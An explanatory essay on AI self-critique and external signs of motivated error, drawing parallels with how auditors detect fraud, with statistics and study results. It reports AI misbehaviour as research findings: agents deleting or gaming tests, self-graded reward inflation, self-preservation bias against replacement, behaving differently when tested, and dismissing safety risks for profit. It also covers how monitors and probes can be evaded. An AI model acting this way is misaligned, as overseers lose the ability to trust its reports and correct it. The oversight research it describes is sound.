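# Self-critique and external indicators of motivated error in misaligned AI models

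## How AI models review themselves and how auditors review companies

Self-critique is the practice of having an AI model examine its own output for faults so that the model or its developer can correct them. Developers use it because models now produce text and code faster than people can read it. The practice assumes that a model will report the faults it finds. This assumption is less reliable for motivated errors, which are mistakes that serve the ends of whoever made them, because the model reviewing the work gains if the mistake goes uncorrected. Auditors face a similar problem with companies. A company's managers write the financial statements that investors use to judge the managers, and an outside auditor has to work out whether the mistakes in those statements are innocent.

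### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. The resulting network has learned a great deal but has no settled way of answering questions until post-training gives it one. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

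Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer can score some tasks directly, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. There is no such check for tone, helpfulness or honesty, so developers have judges compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. Either way, training strengthens whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model can pass the tests by writing a correct program or by writing one that recognises the tests and prints the expected results, and if the tests are the only source of reward, both programs get the same reward.

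A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, whether or not it represents those goals internally. The term covers both a model that learned in training to please its grader and one that plans ways around its overseers. Failing to solve a hard equation merely for lack of ability is not misalignment.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can often learn from reading it. But the model writes the chain of thought the same way it writes the answer, and the text is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer.

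Suppose a coding agent cannot fix a bug and instead deletes the test that exposes the bug. In self-review, the model checks its own output for mistakes, which here means checking whether the patch works. In constitutional critique, the model reviews the patch against a written list of principles, one of which might forbid misleading the user. The critique is then used to revise the answer or train the model. A self-report is the model's statement about what it did or why, such as whether it deleted the test. A confession is a self-report that developers request after the answer and reward in training only for its honesty.

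### Error and fraud in company accounts

Under the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), a company's managers determine its accounting policies, originate its journal entries and are responsible for presenting its financial statements fairly. An auditor from an outside firm then examines the statements and gives an opinion on them. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which *Effective Methods for Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Kassem and Omoteso, 2023) describes as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee.

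A misstatement in a company's accounts can come from fraud or error. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), distinguishes the two by whether the underlying action was intentional. An earlier British edition from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) contains the same sentence about intent. Fraud also involves deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. The revised standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies with calendar-year accounts, it will normally first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts.

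Financial records don't show intent, so the IAASB asks auditors to look for circumstances that go with fraud: an incentive or pressure to commit it, an opportunity, or an attitude that would excuse it. It does not ask them to decide whether fraud has legally occurred. Auditors must also compare management's earlier estimates with the actual outcomes. A series of estimates that all erred in the direction that made management look better would be much harder to attribute to chance than a single wrong estimate.

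The IAASB acknowledges that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely still to miss fraud by managers, who can often alter the records or override the controls that restrain other employees. It also warns that procedures that work well on error may not work on fraud. Likewise, a good record of catching an AI model's ordinary slips is not by itself evidence that the same review would catch a motivated error. The test of intent is harder to apply to AI because what a model intends is in dispute, so the definition of motivated error depends on the author's stakes instead.

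### The self-review threat

Auditors' ethics codes treat checking one's own work as a hazard. The IESBA code describes a self-review threat as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment, made by them or by a colleague in the same firm, on which their present work relies. The code lists this separately from the self-interest threat, in which a financial or other interest sways the accountant. An auditor is therefore considered a poor judge of bookkeeping done by their own firm, even if they have nothing to gain.

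How strictly the rule applies depends on the client. An audit firm may not provide a public interest entity with any service outside the audit that might create a self-review threat. ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services to an audit client* (2025) reproduces the British definition of these entities, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers. The IESBA holds that no safeguard can reduce the threat to an acceptable level for such clients, and the ban applies however small the sums. The firm may still give advice on matters that come up during the audit, provided it takes no management decisions. The code is looser for other clients. A firm may even prepare the accounts it will audit, if the work is routine or mechanical and the firm deals with any serious threat, for example by bringing in a reviewer who had no part in the work.

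A model that grades its own answer may go easy on it both because it has just produced the answer and because it gains if the answer passes. Changing the setting of the review can reduce the first bias without reducing the second.

### Degrees of externality

An external indicator is a sign of motivated error that the model under review neither writes nor can easily change. Few signs fit that description perfectly, so it helps to treat "external" as a matter of degree, as auditors do. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from inside the company alone. Outside evidence can still reach the auditor through the company. When that information is electronic, the auditor should find out, among other things, where the company got it, according to a paragraph that the PCAOB (2025) quotes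 in a policy statement.

The ladder below runs from the least external form of review to the most.

| Form of review | What the reviewed model can still influence |
|---|---|
| Same conversation | The work, the account of how it came about, and the verdict |
| Fresh conversation with the same model | The work and any remarks in it; the verdict still comes from the same weights |
| A copy of the model, set up as a separate reviewer | The work and any remarks in it; the copy has whatever aims training gave the original |
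| A different model | The work, including any passage that would sway or instruct a reviewer |
| Behavioural tests | Its conduct, whenever it can tell a test from real use |
| Readings of internal activity | The activity itself, if training has penalised incriminating readings |
| Records of outcomes | The records, if it has access to them, and the choice of what to attempt |

Reviewing work outside the conversation that produced it can make the review considerably more accurate. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk and varied only where the action appeared. Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it afresh. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ratings made in a fresh conversation scored 0.99 at separating code patches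 that passed their tests from patches that failed. Ratings scored 0.92 when made in the next turn of the same conversation and 0.89 when made within the same response. The inflation was mostly in ratings of the bad patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the leak afresh, and at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. The paper acknowledges that its tasks were simple, and it had little data on models that take badly misaligned actions unprompted.

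The gain was much smaller on a different task. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and scored reviewers on a combined measure of how many planted errors they found and how many of their complaints were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The gain may have been smaller because rating an action and finding defects are different skills. Song's records for the same-model reviews are transcriptions without the raw model output, so the figures deserve less weight than those of Khullar and colleagues.

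The step from a fresh conversation to a copy of the model is the smallest on the ladder. A copy can have its own instructions and tools, and a developer might give it extra training as a critic, but it starts from the same weights. Telling the reviewer whose work it is reading also changes little. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured came from where the patch appeared in the conversation. When they stated in a fresh conversation that the model itself had written the patch, average scores typically changed by no more than half a point out of ten.

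A different model has different weights, and as a reviewer it notices different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the planted-error experiment to reviewers from other developers. One fresh review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh reviews by the original model. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may be due more to GPT-5.4's ability than to its being a different model.

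Different models also share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even across developers and designs. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have given that answer too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves. These results concern shared ignorance, and multiple-choice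 tests don't measure whether two models share aims.

The reviewers described so far all read what the reviewed model wrote. In a behavioural test, the developer instead arranges a situation and records what the model does in it. One such test is stake reversal, in which the developer repeats a task with the model's interest in the answer removed or reversed and checks whether the answer changes. These tests are less reliable when the model recognises them. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the AAP release announcing the review, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Tests can also mislead when the model isn't evading them. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's leniency toward its own patches largely disappeared when it judged patches written by another model, so a developer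 who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other models will overestimate how well it works.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says or chooses to do. As a network runs, numbers called activations pass through its layers, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that accompanies, say, a false statement. The model does not compose its activations the way it composes a sentence. But if developers train the model until the probe no longer detects the pattern, they may remove the pattern without changing the behaviour. Training a probe also requires known examples of the fault, and confirmed motivated errors are scarce.

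The last kind of external evidence is the record of outcomes, such as whether the software crashed or the forecast came true. The model cannot change what happened, although an agent with write access to the logs can change the record. Outcomes arrive late, and a single failure looks the same whether its cause was honest or motivated, so reviewers have to look for a pattern over many cases, as auditors do with management's past estimates. Kassem and Omoteso interviewed 24 auditors from the four largest audit firms, all of whom had detected fraudulent reporting. The methods these auditors used most included two that rely on outside evidence. One was positive confirmation, in which the auditor asks a third party such as a bank to verify a balance, and the other was following up tip-offs from suppliers, employees and customers. The interviews cover only successful detections, so they do not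 show how often the same methods failed.

### How much a sign is worth

If 20 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a motivated error, the base rate, the share of all answers with the error, is 2%. If a sign appears on 12 of those 20 answers and on 49 of the other 980, its sensitivity, the share of answers with the error that it picks up, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of answers without the error on which it appears, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 12, which means the sign is 12 times as likely to appear on an answer with the error as on one without it.

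That sounds decisive and isn't. An overseer who pulls the 61 flagged answers will find a motivated error in 12 of them, about one in five. The general rule is

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio,

and here 20 to 980, multiplied by 12, comes to 12 to 49. Had the base rate been 20%, the same sign would have been right three times out of four. A missing sign is informative too, in a modest way. Of the 939 answers without a flag, 8 are bad, so the chance of a motivated error falls from 2% to a little under 1%.

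The ladder affects this calculation because a model that can keep a sign off its motivated errors lowers the sign's sensitivity without changing its false positive rate. If sensitivity drops from 60% to 5%, the same as the false positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag carries no information about motivated error, even if the sign still works well on ordinary slips.

Adding a second reviewer helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If two reviewers each have a likelihood ratio of 12 and err independently, the ratios multiply to 144, and an answer that both flag is bad about three times in four. If the second merely repeats the first, the chance that such an answer is bad stays at one in five. Kim and colleagues measured how often models agree when both are wrong, and their results suggest that a real pair of reviewers would fall somewhere in between.

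## What makes an error motivated

An overseer can measure how well an indicator picks out motivated errors only after deciding which errors were motivated. Auditors decide by intent. Under a counterfactual definition that also works for AI models, an error is motivated if it would disappear or change direction when only what its author stands to gain changed. For example, a model might misread a blurred 3 as an 8. The error is motivated if the model makes it only when an 8 would raise its own score. If the model would read an 8 whatever depended on it, the error is honest, even when the 8 happens to benefit the model.

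The definition also covers honest errors that the author leaves in place because of the stake. For example, a model can make mistakes equally often in both directions but recheck only the results that count against it, so more of the favourable mistakes survive. Intent is a poor guide to such cases. The American Accounting Association's *Error or Fraud?*, a summary of research on auditors, says that auditors have difficulty recognising omissions as fraudulent and recommends more scepticism towards omissions.

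### The definition as a difference in probability

Let F be an error in the direction that benefits the author under the stake it actually faces. The effect of the stake is

P(F | stake present) − P(F | stake absent or reversed).

F has to mean the same thing in both terms. If a model gains by recording failed tests as passes, then F is that error, even in the run where making it no longer helps the model. The difference between the two terms is zero for honest errors and positive for motivated ones. The analyst should specify the model's stake before looking at the errors, because almost any set of errors that leans in one direction will serve some interest.

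The formula gives a rate and can't show whether a particular error was motivated. If F occurs on 8% of items with the stake and 2% without it, and the stake prevents no errors of that kind, then the stake accounts for three quarters of the F errors made when it is present, but the figures don't show which ones.

Developers are better placed than auditors to run the comparison because they can rerun a model on the same text with one sentence changed, whereas an auditor cannot observe what a finance director would have done with a different bonus. Developers can also repeat the test hundreds of times, which matters because a model's output is usually partly random, so two runs may differ even when the prompts are identical. Some researchers use paired prompts of this kind to label individual answers.

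### Errors that resemble motivated ones

Random errors have no consistent direction, so they roughly cancel out over many cases. A systematic error has a consistent direction, but its cause is unrelated to the model's stake in the result. For example, a script that reads every blank cell as a pass will inflate the score of whichever model is being tested, even after the developer removes the stake. This honest error becomes motivated if the model notices the fault and leaves it alone because it helps.

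Sycophancy depends on what someone else believes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on AI agents that judge other agents' work, describes it as favouring stated positions over truth. If a user says they hope for few failures and the model then finds few, it might be deferring to the user or responding to its own stake. The developer can tell these apart by having the user say they hope for many failures while the model still gains from few. The distinction is less clear if training has rewarded the model for approval, because the model then has a stake in approval too.

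A deliberate liar knows the right answer and reports a different one. Many lies are motivated errors under the definition, because the liar would have told the truth if nothing had depended on the answer. But a lie is not a motivated error if a model tells it because its instructions require it to, since the model would lie just as readily if it had no stake of its own.

A rationalisation also misleads the person who makes it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes honest mistakes from conflict, in which people knowingly argue for whatever suits them, and from bias, in which people sincerely believe what is most convenient. The classic account of sincere bias is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of psychology experiments. Kunda defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about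 the outcome of a reasoning task, and leaves open how the mind represents it. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular conclusion.

According to Kunda, people with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, but accept that conclusion only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that their search was one-sided or that a different goal would have led them to different evidence. In one experiment Kunda describes, researchers led some people to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was beneficial.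 The extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts, so wanting the trait changed how people saw themselves only within the limits of what they already knew.

Critics of this research argued in the 1970s that people might reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fitted their prior beliefs. Changing which trait is desirable weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. A student who expects to do well, and who has just learned that extraverts do well, could infer that they are extraverted without being influenced by a desire to be. The counterfactual test has the same limit, because it can show that an error depends on the stake but not how.

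Language models can produce reasoning that looks like rationalisation. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight models reviewed ambiguous safety documents for a fictional manufacturer, with or without an instruction to maximise profit. The instruction raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. More than 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk in both conditions, but the instruction raised the share that then dismissed it on financial grounds from 6.4% to 11.9%. Three of the eight models barely changed. When the danger was unambiguous, every model raised the alarm with or without the instruction, much as Kunda's account would predict for people. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports similar reasoning in models fine-tuned on misaligned data.

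The models in So's experiment also rated the same risks as less severe under the profit instruction. In So's view, this is evidence that the instruction changed the models' assessment of the danger, not just their willingness to act on it. But the ratings are only what the models reported, and a model could knowingly understate a risk. The form also didn't make clear whether severity meant harm to people or to the business, which is why So relies mainly on the recommendations to the board. Distinguishing a lie from a rationalisation would require evidence of what the model represented internally when it answered.

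### A worked example with 200 test results

A model analyses 200 test results that its developer will use to decide whether to retrain it. An answer key shows that the model recorded 20 results wrongly. In 16 of those, it recorded a fail as a pass, which makes retraining less likely.

If each error were equally likely to go either way, the 20 errors would behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. The number of ways to get 16 or more heads is

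4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196,

which gives a probability of about 0.006. Statisticians call this calculation a sign test.

The result is strong evidence against an even split, but an even split may be the wrong baseline. The more fails there are, the more chances the model has to record a fail as a pass. If 160 of the 200 results are fails and 40 are passes, a model that misreads 10% of each will on average make 16 favourable errors and 4 unfavourable ones, which is exactly the observed pattern, without any influence from the stake.

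Some mistakes are easier to make in one direction. A test that crashes may leave no error message, and a missing message looks like a pass. If 70% of honest errors are favourable, the probability that at least 16 of 20 are favourable is 0.24. The errors may not be independent. A single faulty line of code might have produced 12 of the 16 favourable errors, leaving five distinct favourable mistakes and four unfavourable ones.

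Without a complete answer key, the way people search for errors can make the errors they find lean in one direction. Fang (2021), a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reproduces a study of company accounts that Fang wrote with two co-authors. The study raises the concern that errors that inflate income may be found more often than errors that reduce it, even if both are equally common, because market participants have more reason to look for the inflating ones.

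The probability of 0.006 is also not the probability that the errors were honest, which depends on how common motivated error is. Suppose that one model in 50 in this position has a motivated tendency that puts 80% of its errors in its own favour. It would produce 16 or more favourable errors out of 20 with probability 0.63. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, the likelihood ratio is about 107, and the chance that this model has the tendency is 68%. If 70% of honest errors are favourable, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.7 and the chance to 5%.

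The developer can avoid guessing the baseline by having a fresh copy of the model analyse the same results under a different stake. Removing the stake altogether can mislead, because stakes affect how carefully the model works as well as which way its errors lean. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to be evaluated or to have to justify their judgments. Suppose the model makes 18 favourable and 18 unfavourable errors when nothing depends on the results. With retraining at stake, it checks more carefully and makes 16 favourable errors and 4 unfavourable ones. Because favourable errors have fallen by two, the formula gives a difference slightly below zero, even though the stake has tilted the errors sharply in the favourable direction.

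The developer can then reverse the stake, so that recording fails spares the model retraining. This keeps the pressure on the model and changes only its direction. If the model now records only 4 fails as passes, the rate has dropped from 16/200 to 4/200, or by 6 percentage points. If it still records 16, the tilt toward passes came from the test results or the method of analysis.

### How accounting researchers separate error from intent

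Researchers who study companies can't rerun a financial year with different incentives, so they classify misstatements by what came to light afterwards. A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, sorted restatements in a database from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) into unintentional errors and intentional irregularities. According to Fang's study, they searched for variants of the words "fraud" and "irregularity", and checked whether the SEC had taken enforcement action and whether anyone had investigated the company's accounting. They classified 26.4% of the restatements as irregularities and the rest as errors.

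Hennes and colleagues found that share prices fell by 14% when companies announced restatements in the irregularity group and by 2% in the error group. Fraud-related class action lawsuits followed most of the irregularities but only one of the errors. Both checks support the classification, but they are not fully independent of it, because investors and lawyers read the same announcements and follow the same investigations as the researchers. An announcement that mentions fraud is therefore likely to provoke both a sell-off and a lawsuit.

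The size of the price fall is also an unreliable measure of what investors thought of the misconduct. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, compared the GAO database with detailed histories of SEC enforcement cases. In cases that led to enforcement, shares lost an average of about 8% of their value on the announcements in the database and about 50% on the other announcements about the same cases. Investors had often learned of the misconduct before the restatement. Karpoff and colleagues also found that 89.4% of the events in the database led to no federal charges of fraud, so the irregularity group is much wider than the set of cases charged as fraud.

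Labels from other databases have similar problems. Yust's *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* reports that many restatements labelled fraudulent in a widely used commercial database lacked credible allegations of fraud, and that many frauds never led to a restatement. Fang's study acknowledges that under the Hennes method, intent amounts to "what the 'policeman' says", so a motivated misstatement that nobody investigates is classified as an error.

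Incentives cannot replace these labels, because errors caused by incompetence can look motivated. *Accounting Restatements* points out that researchers often assume managers of poorly performing companies scheme to improve their earnings, although poor accounts need not come from malfeasance. A struggling company may simply have weaker accountants. Similarly, a model may face retraining because it does this kind of work badly, so comparing models with high and low stakes would confuse ability with motive. Changing the stakes for a single model avoids this problem.

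The model of reporting in Fang's study makes the advantage precise. A company's reported earnings are

r = v + n + b,

where v is true earnings, n is honest error and b is the bias that the manager adds. Investors see only r. If a developer could reverse the stake for an AI model in the same position, b would change sign while v stayed the same and n averaged out over many runs. The average difference between the two sets of reports would be 2b, provided the reversed stake pulled equally hard. The true value v cancels, so the developer could measure the bias without an answer key.

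Honest errors also make bias easier to hide. Fang and colleagues found that intentional misstatements were harder to detect in industries where unintentional ones were more common. As honest errors became more common, intentional misstatements first became more frequent, then less. The researchers attribute the decline to investors responding less to noisy earnings, which leaves managers less to gain from inflating them.

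### The objection that a model has no motives

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning, without assigning the models a personality or a party. No model's answers had a strong positive correlation with people's. This is some evidence for the objection that a language model wants nothing and so can't make motivated errors. But the cues in these studies, such as what a party's leaders support, affect people who belong to a party, and a model without a party has nothing at stake in them. Several models also declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some comparisons.

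Errors count as motivated if they depend on the stake, whether or not the model wants anything. Training alone can produce that dependence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1, with the grade serving as its reward in training. An honest grade for an imperfect answer is below 1, so the model always earns more by giving itself a 1, even for nonsense. Training therefore reinforces inflated grades, and the experiments found this inflation.

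Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) measured dependence on a stake directly in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored better on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the replacement in the first role but supported it in the second. Most models did so in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without extended reasoning.

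Since the facts were identical, at least one of the two recommendations in each reversal was wrong. Random answering can't explain the pattern, because it would produce just as many reversals against the model's assigned role, and those were extremely rare. Subtracting the rate of those opposite reversals from the reported rate gives exactly the difference in the definition above, where F is a recommendation to keep the old system. The bias was greatest when the new system was better by less than two percentage points, where a model could most easily find a reason for either choice. Migliarini and colleagues define the "self" in self-preservation as the system's role in the given context and say the term doesn't imply that the system is conscious.

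A sceptic could still reply that the models were only playing the part they were given. The same question arises for So's experiment, in which the profit belonged to the company and the prompt told the models to pursue it. So argues that obedience can't explain the results, because an equally forceful instruction to put safety first produced almost no change. However, the models may already have been prioritising safety by default, which would leave that instruction little to add. The phrase "sound business judgment" also moved judgments by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.3 points from a bare instruction to maximise profit, so the results don't correspond very closely to the stated objective. Both experiments show that a model's judgments can depend on an assigned interest, but they are weaker evidence about interests that a model acquired in training.

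A definition that leaves out intent can't assign blame. It also discards information about how whoever made the error will behave elsewhere. After restatements that corrected irregularities, investors responded less to a company's earnings reports for 11 quarters, according to research described by CPA Practice Advisor (2014). That caution is reasonable if a manager who deceived them once may do so again. For an AI model, intent affects what the developer should do next. If training has only biased the model's judgment, correcting the reward may remove the bias, but a model that misreports as part of a plan might respond to the same correction by hiding its errors better.

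A behavioural test can also miss a stake that influenced the model only during training. The self-grading model may keep giving itself full marks after its developer stops using the grade as a reward. Changing the stake in the prompt would then not change the grades, and their inflation would look like honest systematic error. The developer would have to train a second model without the reward and compare the two to find the cause.

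## Self-review of ordinary mistakes

Self-review is most likely to work on honest errors, because the model gains nothing by leaving them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A second pass can also use knowledge that the first didn't. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can distort the rest. When the model reviews the answer, it has the whole text available from the start.

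### Recognising a flaw and stating it

In an early test of self-review on realistic text, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) trained language models on human examples to summarise some aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had planted to mislead. Reviewers caught that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, and about the same share of their criticisms was valid either way.

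Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to fault. These models are weak by today's standards, and the researchers hadn't used reinforcement learning on them, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it separates judging whether an answer contains any flaw from writing down what the flaw is, two abilities that are easy to confuse. Saunders and colleagues trained the same network to do both, so any knowledge it used for the yes-or-no judgment was also available when it wrote a critique.

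Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to recognise flaws in its answers with its ability to state them. They had the model write two answers to a question, then chose between them using either the model's own yes-or-no score or its critiques. In the second method, an answer counted as poor if a human found the critique of it valid and severe. If the score picks better answers than the critiques do, the model can recognise flaws that it doesn't state. The score did better for summaries and a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about as large in big models as in small ones.

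The gap can appear even when the model isn't withholding anything. Its yes-or-no score may rest on a hunch rather than a flaw anyone could point to. For instance, the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor. But a model that deliberately kept quiet about flaws would produce the same gap, so a developer can't tell from the gap why a flaw went unstated.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a proposal for solving climate change, where judging the answer raises economic questions as hard as the original question.

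### What a second pass gains and loses

When a model reviews its own answer, it can correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both effects in 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer without new information. The three benchmarks covered yes-or-no questions about a passage, arithmetic word problems, and problems about inferring causes from correlations.

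Let A be the share of answers that were right the first time. Let R be the share of wrong answers that the second pass fixes, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got only 17.4% of the arithmetic problems right at first. The second pass fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. If a better model had the same two rates but got 90% right at first, it would start with nine right answers for every wrong one, and the second pass would lower its accuracy by almost 14 points. At these rates, the second pass lowers accuracy when first-time accuracy is above about 65%.

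Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about causes. In a separate comparison on the yes-or-no questions, all five wordings of the request lowered average accuracy. The wordings that pushed the model harder to change its answer turned more right answers into wrong ones and didn't fix enough wrong answers to make up for it.

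Better models also have less to gain from a second pass for another reason. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Li's finding that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, because their remaining errors are deeper. In the formula, such a model has a high A and a low R. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared correction methods on common sense, mathematics and code. The methods took a lot of time but could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. They added little for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, probably because these models have already done much of their checking by the time they answer.

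A developer could try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a second pass would help. For one model on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. For another model on the causal problems, revision every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but there was no gain when the classifier chose. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

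### Feedback from tests and tools

The trade-off improves when the reviewer gets new information. A failed test shows the model that its answer is wrong, and a passed test gives it a reason to keep the answer. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) observe that successful self-correction in earlier research typically relied on an outside signal, such as feedback from a tool or from running the code. Some developers have instead trained models specifically to correct their answers.

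Coding agents now depend heavily on such signals. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to give the agent a check it can run, such as a set of tests or a screenshot to compare with a design. The agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until it passes. Without a check, it stops when the work looks finished. Users can also install a script that prevents the agent from stopping until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row. Anthropic also recommends asking the agent for the test output instead of accepting its claim that the tests passed.

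A separate reviewer that can use the finished product has a similar advantage. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic compared two systems that each built a video game maker from a one-sentence request. The first, a single agent, produced a program that looked plausible, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The second added a planning agent and an evaluator that clicked through the running program as a user would. Its game was playable, but the system cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the planner may account for part of the improvement.

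In early runs, the evaluator was too lenient. It found real problems, rationalized them as unimportant, and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable. According to the post, making a separate evaluator sceptical was still far easier than making the building agent critical of its own work. When a stronger Claude model became available, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks that the model could already do reliably, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

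Companies also now routinely use AI models for review. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a group of agents reviews nearly every code change at the company, though people still decide whether to approve each one. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the system was introduced, but those comments may not all identify real faults. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

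Tests catch only the faults they cover. They also stop being outside evidence if the agent can edit them, as in the earlier example of an agent that deletes the test exposing its bug.

### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

Without a tool to help, models often leave errors in their own answers that they are able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed this by planting the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. For example, if the planted text says that 1 + 1 is 3, a model might explain the mistake at length when it appears in the user's message but end its turn without comment when it appears in its own answer.

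Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text),

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers on 60% of problems when the user makes the error and on 30% when the error is in its own text has a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that weren't reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allowed the experiment, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

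Lack of knowledge can't explain this difference, because the same model corrected the same error when the user made it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples, most of which show polished answers. In four common collections, the typical example contained no words that often mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

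When Tsui added such a word, "Wait", after the planted error, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%. Tsui also trained one small model further on 5,306 examples containing corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Hardly any of those examples were mathematical, although the test problems were, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

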